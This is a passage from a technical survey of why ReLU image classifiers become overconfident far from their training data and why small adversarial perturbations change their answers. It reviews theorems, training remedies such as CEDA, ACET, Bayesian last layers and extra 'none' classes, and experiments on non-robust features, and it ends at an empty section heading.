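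The theorem does not give the distance at which confidence becomes high. In this example, confidence reaches 99.9% when 0.1a − 1 = 6.9, so the factor a is about 79. If the tank slope were 0.501 instead of 0.6, a would have to be about 7,900 for the same confidence.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent the effect, because dividing all logits by a constant doesn't change which one grows fastest. With a temperature of 5, the confidence at a = 100 drops to 86%, but it still reaches 99.9% at about a = 355. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) multiplied random noise images by 2,000 and gave them to a CIFAR-10 network. Its average confidence was 98.7% without temperature scaling and 98.4% with it. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, since these answers have high confidence.

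### Pixels have a maximum value

The brightest pixel in the toy network's example image is 0.75, so the image can become only a third brighter before that pixel is pure white. This raises the network's confidence from 67% to 75%, whereas making the image five times as bright would raise it to 99.3%. A photograph that already contains a white pixel cannot move outwards along its ray at all.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. It does not cover photographs of decoys or patched trucks, or slightly perturbed photographs, because their pixel values are all in the normal range. The theorem is more relevant to inputs with no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) derives a corollary for networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a time, where the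 time can grow indefinitely. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting form just a few years beyond the observed time points.

To test how much inputs must be scaled up in practice, Hein and colleagues generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise for each network and searched for the smallest scaling factor that gave each image 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then clipped the scaled images, setting every value above 1 to 1. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence.

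The theorem does not explain the result after clipping. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to exactly 1, which gives a nearly white image with scattered specks. This image is no longer on the original ray, and it is not especially far from the training data by the theorem's standards. The clipping test is separate empirical evidence that valid images can get very high confidence without resembling any class.

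### Logits that fade with distance

High confidence far from the data is not an unavoidable result of the softmax. Hein and colleagues also proved a theorem about RBF networks that end in a softmax. In these networks, the logit for class k is a weighted sum over the training images,

the sum over l of αₖₗ × exp(−γ × squared distance from x to training image l).

Each exponential fades to zero as x moves away from its training image, so all logits approach zero and the softmax outputs become equal. The theorem specifies how far away is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training image, and let α be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With K classes, every softmax output is within ε of 1/K if

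r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)).

The proof uses the fact that the difference between any two logits is at most α × exp(−γr²), which the condition makes no larger than ln(1 + Kε). For ten classes with γ = 1 and α = 100, every output is between 9% and 11% once r exceeds 2.64. Multiplying the weights by 100 increases that distance only to 3.40.

In the 2014 comparison between maxout and RBF networks, the RBF network differed in both its output layer and its hidden units, so the effects of the two could not be separated. The theorem removes that ambiguity for inputs far from the data, because both kinds of network here use a softmax and differ only in how their logits behave. It does not provide a practical replacement, however, and Hein and colleagues left obtaining the same guarantee for a class of neural networks as an open problem.

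### Training for low confidence

If high confidence on unfamiliar inputs came mainly from the unbounded outer regions, methods that lower confidence in those regions should also lower it on real unfamiliar photographs. Several groups have built such methods, and their results test how much of the high confidence the theorem explains.

Hein and colleagues tried two training methods. CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) fills half of each training batch with blurred noise images and penalises the network for high confidence on them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to find the version on which the network is most confident, then penalises high confidence on that version. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

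| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Perturbed test photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

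Neither CEDA nor ACET increased the test error, which stayed at about 9%. CEDA lowered confidence on the noise used in training, but small changes to that noise raised it again. With ACET, confidence stayed low even after such changes. Neither method affected confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects or classrooms, so the network's high confidence on those photographs has a different cause from its high confidence on noise.

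The drop in confidence on perturbed photographs is surprising because ACET networks never saw any during training. But it barely helps detect them. When a perturbed photograph was paired at random with an ordinary one, confidence was lower on the perturbed one in only 51% of pairs, barely better than guessing.

ACET networks still consist of ReLU units, so the theorem applies to them too. The median factor by which noise images had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Behaviour outside the range of valid images is a poor guide to behaviour inside it, though. When the scaled CIFAR-100 noise images were clipped to that range, none kept more than 95% confidence, compared with 99.8% of them under ordinary training.

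*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a classifier to have low confidence on images that lie between the classes. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each training image into a short numerical code. Optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another with the least total movement, then divides a space of random points into cells, one per code. The researchers select the 10% of borders between cells where the two codes differ most in direction. They blend codes across these borders and decode the blends into ambiguous pictures that mix features of different images. These pictures make up half of each training batch, and the classifier learns to spread its confidence evenly across the classes for them.

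On CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence from 84% to 13% on house numbers and from 86% to 65% on CIFAR-100 photographs, but raised test error from 5.8% to 7.5%. When Tang and colleagues retrained networks with the older methods, ACET reduced confidence on house numbers only from 84% to 82%, whereas Hein and colleagues had reported a drop from 80% to 26%. The benefit of noise training for house numbers evidently depends on details of the set-up. For CIFAR-100 photographs, both papers found little or no benefit.

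The difference between the two approaches is clearer on ImageNet. Training on noise changed average confidence on five collections of unfamiliar photographs by at most 1.2 percentage points. Training on ambiguous pictures lowered average confidence on all five. For example, it fell from 44% to 35% on one general collection and from 36% to 31% on photographs of plants and animals. This suggests much of the high confidence on unfamiliar photographs arises close to the known classes.

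The ImageNet gains were modest. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, the network still accepted 49% of the plants and animals, down from 53%. Test error rose from 23.9% to 26.4%. Average confidence on familiar photographs rose from 80% to 89% while accuracy fell to 74%, which implies strong overconfidence. This is hard to reconcile with the calibration error of under 3% that the paper reports for the same method.

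### Changing the limit

Other remedies change what happens at infinity. Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the single set of last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, and averaged the predictions over it. This is a Bayesian approach, in which the spread of the distribution represents uncertainty about the weights. For two classes, let φ be the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, μ the average weights and Σ their covariance matrix. The log-odds are then approximately

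z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far out on a ray, the numerator and denominator of z both grow in proportion to the distance, so z approaches a constant. With a single activation, an average weight of 1 and a variance of 1, the limit is 1.6, which caps the confidence at 83%. z has the same sign as μᵀφ, so the predicted class is always the one the average weights give.

The theorem guarantees a cap on confidence, but the cap can be close to 100%. If the variance in this example is 0.01, the limit is 16 and the cap is above 99.9999%. Confidence also varied widely in the ten-class experiments, which the two-class proof does not cover. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. A version with distributions over all layers, which takes more computation, reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

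Kristiadi and colleagues had also used uniform noise to tune the spread of the weights, so noise was a favourable test. In the two-class networks, the improvement came with lower confidence on familiar images. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, confidence fell from 96% to 76%.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same researchers (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) later traced the remaining overconfidence to how fast uncertainty grows. The variance of the logits in a Bayesian ReLU network grows with the square of the distance from the training data, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the logits themselves. They added an infinite set of ReLU features whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so that the uncertainty eventually outgrows the logits and the confidence falls to its minimum.

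An ordinary "none of these" class, though a simpler idea, has the same weakness as the other classes. Its logit is also a straight line in the final region, so far enough out it is the largest only if it has the steepest slope. Suppose the network in the table also had a "none" logit of 0.5a + 15 along the ray. At a = 100, the "none" logit is 65 and the tank logit is 60, so the network outputs "none" with 99.3% confidence. At a = 200, they are 115 and 120, so it outputs "tank" with the same confidence.

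Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) removed this weakness in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They computed the extra logit from the squares of the last hidden layer's activations, using only positive weights. When an input is multiplied by a factor a, this logit grows with the square of a, so it eventually exceeds any logit that grows linearly. They proved that a ReLU network with this extra class classifies almost every input as "none" once a is large enough.

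They tested the method on noise multiplied by 10,000, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted 99% to 100% of the noise on five datasets, and networks with the squared logit accepted none. Networks with an ordinary extra class accepted none on MNIST, but an average of 20% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on house numbers over five training runs. The error margins suggest that each run accepted either all of the noise or none of it, as one would expect if the result depends on which class happens to have the steepest slope.

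The squared logit made almost no difference on realistic unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, Rashid and colleagues report that the network with the ordinary extra class accepted 5.7% of these images on average, the squared version accepted 6.0%, and a standard network accepted 51%. Both extra-class networks were trained with the same 300,000 assorted photographs as examples of "none", and these photographs evidently produced the improvement.

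Another method in the comparison, DDU, estimates how densely the training data fill the space of last-layer activations and treats sparse areas as unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues' ray argument helps such methods. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a system for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, uses it to show that the estimated density falls to zero far from the data, because the activations move off to infinity. DDU rejected all of the scaled noise but accepted 38% of the realistic unfamiliar images, so a perfect score far from the data does not guarantee a good one on photographs. Its comparison with the extra-class methods is not entirely fair, because DDU had no extra photographs to train on.

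### Newer architectures

The theorem assumes piecewise linear units, but many current image classifiers use smooth ones such as GELU. A GELU unit multiplies its input by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input increases, so for large inputs it behaves almost like a ReLU. The proof still does not apply as it stands, because a smooth network does not divide its input space into finitely many linear regions.

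In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small GELU networks to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 of 15 networks kept growing in both directions. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but a trained network usually contains some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right. At inputs of 200 and −200, one network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, which fits straight-line growth. These networks had one input and no softmax, so the result supports the idea that logits can keep growing in GELU classifiers but doesn't demonstrate it. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to networks without normalisation, partly because other researchers have found that outputs on unfamiliar real images often drift towards a constant, less confident answer.

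Normalisation affects how logits grow far from the training data more than the choice of unit does. Layer normalisation takes a layer's outputs for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It turns the outputs 1, 2 and 3 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and it gives the same result for 100, 200 and 300, so the overall scale disappears. Batch normalisation, which is common in older convolutional networks, does not remove the scale, because after training it uses fixed averages from the training data. Rashid and colleagues note that logits can then still grow without limit.

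In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network is enough to bound its trained output for every input. The trained output, averaged over random starting weights, is a sum of the similarities between the new input and each training input, each multiplied by a coefficient set by training. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture. Without layer normalisation, it grows with the size of the input, and for some training sets the output grows without limit. Layer normalisation keeps the similarity bounded, so the output is bounded too.

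The result depends on several assumptions:

- The network has infinite width and a single numerical output.
- Training minimises squared error and runs until it converges.
- The bound applies to the average over random starting weights, so an individual network could exceed it.
- The training inputs are sufficiently distinct for the training similarities to determine a unique solution.

The main version of the theorem covers ReLU, and an extension covers GELU and the similar Swish unit. Both are restricted to squared error. The theorem does not carry over directly to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, because that training can enlarge the weights indefinitely instead of converging.

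Ziomek and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that layer normalisation alone is not enough. They start from a purely linear network that can fit its training data perfectly with many different weights, then construct a network with layer normalisation that can match its outputs. No single bound holds for all the weights that fit the training data equally well, so the guarantee depends on which of these solutions gradient descent reaches.

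Their experiments used ordinary finite networks. Networks with two hidden layers of 128 units continued the trend at the edge of the training data in a straight line, but levelled off when they included layer normalisation. In a test on protein structure, networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. Layer normalisation raised the share of variance explained from 31% to 50% on the larger proteins, but made little difference on small ones. None of the experiments involved classification, so they did not measure confidence.

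*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer, the design behind many recent image classifiers, has bounded output if it normalises its final activations, regardless of what the earlier layers do. For fixed weights, scaling the input by a factor a therefore cannot push the logits to infinity, so the conclusion of Hein and colleagues' theorem does not hold for such a network.

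The bound can still be far too high to prevent high confidence. After layer normalisation without learned rescaling, a vector of 768 activations has a length of about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their log-odds can reach 27.7 before any constant is added, while 99.9% confidence requires only 6.9. Longer weight vectors raise the bound, and cross-entropy training tends to lengthen them.

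A bound on the logits themselves leads to the same problem. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes a training method that rescales the logit vector to length 1, then divides it by a temperature. Without that division, a ten-class network could not exceed 24% confidence on any input. A temperature of 0.1 raises the maximum to 99.98%. The network can then fit its training labels closely, but an unfamiliar input can reach the same confidence if its logits point in the right direction.

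## Proofs that small perturbations can change the answer

Other theorems concern inputs very close to real ones. Some apply to networks with random weights, some to trained networks, and some to any classifier on a particular kind of data. Most assume two classes and a network with a single output that acts as the log-odds, so its sign gives the class. The size of a perturbation in these theorems is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's coordinates.

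### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks before training, when their weights are still random. They proved that in most of these networks, a small perturbation can reverse the answer for almost any input. The perturbation's length is about the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so, ignoring constants, the perturbation is 1.8% as long as the photograph. A 224 × 224 colour photograph, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so the figure is 0.26%. If a typical value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the perturbation is spread evenly, each value changes by about 2.3 brightness steps in the small photograph and a third of a step in the large one. The constants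 grow with depth, so a deep network could need a much longer perturbation.

The √d is easiest to see in a network with one linear layer. Suppose each of the d input coordinates is 1 or −1, so the input vector has length √d, and each weight is random with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The output is a sum of d terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1. Its gradient is the weight vector, whose length is also about 1. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along that vector, against the output's sign, is therefore enough to reverse the answer. This is the earlier linear argument with Euclidean length in place of a limit per pixel.

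In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so a proof must show that it changes little nearby. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, break the argument into three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at the original input is at most a in size.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
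3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

If the output is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. That is more than a, so the output becomes negative.

The third fact is hard to prove for ReLU networks because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Daniely and Schacham showed that a short step switches off only a few of the units that were clearly on, but their proof required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed most of this restriction by bounding the change in the gradient layer by layer. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) dropped the upper limit on width. Its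 proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses rotations of the input to prove that small perturbations can change a random convolutional network's answer. Rotating the list of channel values at every position has the same effect as drawing new first-layer weights, so a fair share of an input's rotated versions get each answer. In high dimensions, a small extra rotation turns almost any version into one with the other answer. But the size of this perturbation depends on the number of channels per position, and a colour photograph has only three. Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to the one proved for fully connected networks, which depends on the total number of input values, and showed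 that one gradient step finds the perturbation with a probability of at least 95%.

| Result | Network | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no layer exponentially wider than another |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, many kinds of unit | Wide layers, with no upper limit |
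| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Fixed depth; channels outnumber the logarithm of the input size |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth variants of ReLU | Fixed depth; similar condition on channels; width must not grow much between layers |

Only Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers confidence as well as the label. The perturbed output has the opposite sign and is at least as large in magnitude as the original, so the network is at least as confident in its new answer. But with standard starting weights, the log-odds are typically about 1 or less, so confidence is typically at most about 73%, and the theorem does not explain near-certainty. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that sufficiently deep random networks compute an almost constant function, so small perturbations have almost no effect on their output.

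None of these theorems covers trained networks. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled every image to a length of 28, the square root of the number of inputs (784), so the theoretical distance was about 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, they found a perturbation a few units long that changed the network's answer.

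### A dataset on which training picks the fragile network

A trained network could be fragile because the task has no robust solution, or because training leads to a fragile solution when robust ones exist. A small clustered dataset shows how the second case can happen.

Each image has 16 pixels, with values from −1 (black) through 0 (mid-grey) to 1 (white). There are eight kinds of tank picture and eight kinds of truck picture. Each kind has its own white pixel, which is among the first eight pixels for tanks and the last eight for trucks. The other pixels are mid-grey, apart from slight variation between images.

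Two ReLU networks classify these pictures correctly. The averaging network has two units, one that sums the first eight pixels and one that sums the last eight. Its log-odds for "tank" are the first unit minus the second. The separating network has 16 units, one per pixel, each computing max(0, 2 × pixel − 1), which is positive only if the pixel is more than halfway from grey to white. Its log-odds are the sum of the first eight units minus the sum of the last eight. Both networks give log-odds of 1 for a typical tank picture and −1 for a typical truck picture.

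Suppose an attacker takes a tank picture, darkens the first eight pixels by e and brightens the last eight by e. In the averaging network, the tank unit falls to 1 − 8e and the truck unit rises to 8e, so the log-odds are 1 − 16e. They reach zero at e = 1/16, where the perturbation has a length of √16 × 1/16 = 0.25. The same perturbation leaves fifteen of the separating network's units off and lowers its log-odds only to 0.875. To change that network's answer, the attacker must darken the white pixel and brighten one truck pixel by about a half each, which is a perturbation of length 0.71. This is half the distance to the nearest truck picture, and no classifier can guarantee a larger distance for every picture.

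The gap widens as the number of kinds grows. With 100 kinds and 100 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to change the averaging network's answer, while no perturbation shorter than 0.71 changes the separating network's.

Gradient descent tends towards the averaging network. A unit that counts towards "tank" starts with tiny random weights, and because the images vary, it is on for some images of every kind. Each update adds to its weights a little of every tank image for which it is on, and subtracts a little of every such truck image. The tank patterns build up until the unit is on for all tank images, while the truck images are subtracted only until the unit is off for them. If the network learns one kind of tank image more slowly, the loss on that kind stays higher, so it produces larger updates until it catches up. The unit ends up weighting the eight tank pixels about equally.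 The labels don't distinguish one kind of tank from another, so training doesn't push the units to specialise.

If longer training multiplies the log-odds by 6.9, the network assigns "tank" a probability of 99.9% on a tank picture, but the answer still changes at a perturbation length of 0.25. At twice that length, the log-odds are −6.9, and the network assigns "truck" a probability of 99.9%.

### Theorems about trained networks

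In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. They considered m training images of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, as the white-pixel pictures are. For such data, there is a robust network whose answers can be changed only by a perturbation of length proportional to √d. But gradient descent with infinitely small steps, once it fits the training data, heads towards a network that a perturbation of length of order √(d/m) can fool. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on every training image. It depends only on the data, so it also works on any other two-layer network that this training might produce.

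This theorem comes closest to explaining high confidence. Vardi and colleagues proved that the output for the perturbed image has the wrong sign and is at least as far from zero as the network's least confident correct output on the training images. Since this training also makes the weights grow without limit, the network's confidence in the wrong answer approaches 100% as training continues.

The theorem's main restriction is on the amount of training data. With 3,072 input dimensions, it allows at most 1,024 training images, even if they are exactly perpendicular, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. It also covers only perturbations of the training images. But in experiments with many more training examples than input dimensions, the perturbation from the proof still changed almost all the predicted labels.

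*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new images and much larger training sets. Its data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. There is a robust network that only perturbations longer than √d/8 can fool, but training leads to one that a perturbation of order √(d/k) can fool. The trained network still classifies almost all new images correctly, so test accuracy does not reveal the weakness. Making the network wider does not help. If the clusters are tight, giving each image the label of its nearest training image would be robust, so the weakness comes from the solution that training finds. The theorem covers only the predicted label, not the network's confidence in it.

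Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that the first-layer units come to average the cluster centres after a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps. Their proof assumes a fixed second layer and very small initial weights. It also requires the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which for ten clusters means ten billion inputs, ignoring constants. Averaging seems to need far fewer in practice, since it appeared in their simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 inputs.

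Li, Pan and colleagues test the mechanism more directly with a remedy, which is to label each training image with its cluster. Gradient descent then provably learns one feature per cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier is about as robust as possible. They also trained ResNet18 networks on real images, using either two broad classes, such as odd and even digits, or the usual ten. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-class networks were more robust to perturbations when used to make the two-class decision. This supports the averaging account, but averaging cannot fully explain the fragility, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on ten labels and are still easy to fool. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine features in more complicated ways, for instance by merging several recognisable parts of an object into one fragile feature.

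### Compressed features

The averaging network responds to changes along one direction. A tank picture is 1.41 away from the nearest truck picture, but only 0.5 of that distance lies along this direction. An attacker who moves the tank picture by 0.5 along it therefore changes the network's output as much as replacing it with the truck picture would. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, call this feature compression. They found that it can reduce robustness to 1/√d of the best possible.

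*Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026) gives a linear example that starts from d random vectors, each with a length of about √d. Each data point is the sum of these vectors with a plus or minus sign on each, which gives 2^d points, and the sign on the last vector determines the point's class. A linear network can classify every point correctly only if it ignores the first d − 1 vectors, so it can use only the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to all the others. That part lies in the one remaining direction out of d, so its length is typically about 1. As a result, a perturbation of roughly constant length reverses the network's answer, even though points of different classes are at least a fixed multiple of √d apart.

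This result holds for any linear network that classifies the data perfectly, however its weights were obtained, and it concerns only the label. Gao and colleagues compared the predicted compression with measurements in ten trained networks with 12 inputs. In nine of them, the predicted and measured compression ratios agreed to within 0.05. The tenth did not use the predicted direction, and its compression was far weaker than predicted.

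For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues proved that a perturbation needs to cover only the part of the direct route that lies along the gradients of the two class outputs. The theorem treats the network as linear near the input and does not establish that this part must be short. They report that trained networks for MNIST and ImageNet behave similarly, which makes compression a plausible description of the networks' fragility, but the proofs do not establish that it is the single root cause. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, starts from a different point and reaches a compatible result, showing that networks with a compressible structure can have a few highly sensitive directions that attackers can exploit.

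### Errors are close to everything in high dimensions

Other proofs make no assumption about the network. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional data to fall within a narrow range of values in any given direction. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a point is typically about 1/√n in size, so almost all points lie close to the equator, whichever two opposite points one chooses as the poles.

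Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around one pole that covers 1% of the unit sphere. In 500 dimensions, that cap reaches to within 2.33/√500 = 0.10 of the equator, so a typical point, which lies near the equator, is about 0.10 from an error. By the isoperimetric inequality, errors of any other shape with the same total area are at least as close to the average point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, linked the error rate of any classifier to the average distance to its nearest error. In 500 dimensions, increasing that distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. They then trained a ReLU network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors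 at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A network with squared units instead of ReLUs learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data. With a million training points, it made no errors on another 20 million samples, but its boundary was wrong in most directions.

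In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument from the sphere to the unit cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They proved that most images in a class have an adversarial example within a small Euclidean distance, unless the class is highly concentrated in a small part of the cube. Their bound guarantees nothing for large images if the limit is instead on how much each pixel can change.

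A similar argument applies to noise that researchers add themselves, and it needs no assumption about photographs because the noise has a known distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the Gaussian form of the isoperimetric inequality. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the noise has a standard deviation of s in each input value. At least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33s of an image that the network misclassifies, although the noise moves each copy about 55s from the original photograph. The result applies to trained networks, but only to perturbations of noisy images.

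These geometric results are about labels and give no confidence figures. Montanari and Wu also point out that the results explain why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

### Why random noise misses the weakness

Random testing rarely exposes these errors, because random changes mostly cancel, as they did in the linear example. Suppose a classifier's boundary is flat near an image and lies at a distance ε from it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that in n dimensions, the chance that a random perturbation of length up to δ crosses the boundary is at most

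½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With 3,072 inputs and random perturbations up to ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one, that is about one in ten million. In the smaller averaging network, if each of the 16 pixels randomly moves up or down by 0.07, only one of the 65,536 possible combinations changes the answer for a typical tank picture.

Sutton and colleagues also tested trained networks. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. With perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack, at least one changed the answer on only 2.6% of images. At ten times the length, the share was 41%. For a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, which has far more inputs, the share was 2.5% even at ten times the length.

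The 41% is much higher than the formula predicts, since 2,000 tries with a one in ten million chance each would succeed on about 0.02% of images. The gap may arise because real boundaries curve or because the attack did not find the shortest perturbation. The overall pattern still holds, and as a practical consequence, training CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images lowered their accuracy considerably without making them much less vulnerable.

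### The objection from human vision

A bound that holds for every classifier on some kind of data should also hold for people. If photographs were spread out like points on a sphere or in a cube, most photographs of cats would be a tiny change away from a picture that people see as something else. Everyday experience suggests that they are not. Daniely and Schacham note that adversarial examples are a puzzle only because people can do the same task without being fooled. Photographs therefore probably do not meet the conditions of the geometric theorems. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry. The bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images may have a structure to which it does not apply.

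Daniely and Schacham respond by looking for the cause in the network. Their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists, so human robustness does not contradict it. Human robustness does not contradict the theorems about gradient descent either, because they come with an explicit construction of a robust network for the same data.

People might also have weaknesses like these that no one has found. An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not that of a person's visual system, and random changes would be unlikely to reveal such a weakness. This argument is less convincing for the smallest perturbations. People can't notice a change of a third of a brightness step per pixel, so it could hardly make them mistake most cats for trucks.

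## Experiments that change the training data: non-robust features

The theorems about gradient descent show that training can settle on fragile patterns when the data are simple and artificial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such patterns in photographs. They kept the ordinary training procedure and changed only the training images and their labels. They concluded that small perturbations can mislead a network by altering patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the class in real images.

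### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Their definitions are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

- A useful feature satisfies E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over the data. Its value tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
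- A robust feature satisfies E[min y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum covers every perturbation δ open to the attacker. On average, it still indicates the right class after the worst perturbation of each image.
- A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0, so a perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose two independent measurements, u and v, help tell tanks from trucks. The first averages 1 for tanks and −1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71, so they predict the class equally well. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.4, the average for u falls to 0.42 and the average for v falls to −2.12, so only u is robust by these definitions.

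### Why a confident error can be reasonable

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the class, so it does not favor u over v. The best classifier for this example uses both, with log-odds for "tank" of 2u + 20v. For an average tank, each measurement contributes 2, so the log-odds are 4 and the confidence is 98%. If an attacker lowers v from 0.1 to −0.3, the log-odds become 2 − 6 = −4, and the classifier predicts "truck" with 98% confidence.

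As in the earlier Gaussian example, this figure is correct for the training data. Real images with these two measurements are rare, but 98% of them would be trucks. The image contains the evidence the network learned to use, although a person who can perceive only u sees an unchanged tank.

Adversarial training changes how much weight each measurement gets. For Gaussian data, Ilyas and colleagues proved that it keeps the class averages but replaces each variance s² with

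½s² + 1/λ + √(s²/λ + ¼s⁴),

where λ shrinks as the allowed perturbation grows. With λ = 4, the log-odds in the example become 1.37u + 0.66v. The average tank then gets 81%, and the same attack lowers this only to 76%. The cost is that accuracy on normal images falls from 92% to 85%. The formula rests on an approximation that becomes exact only with very many inputs, so these numbers are just an illustration.

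### A robustified training set

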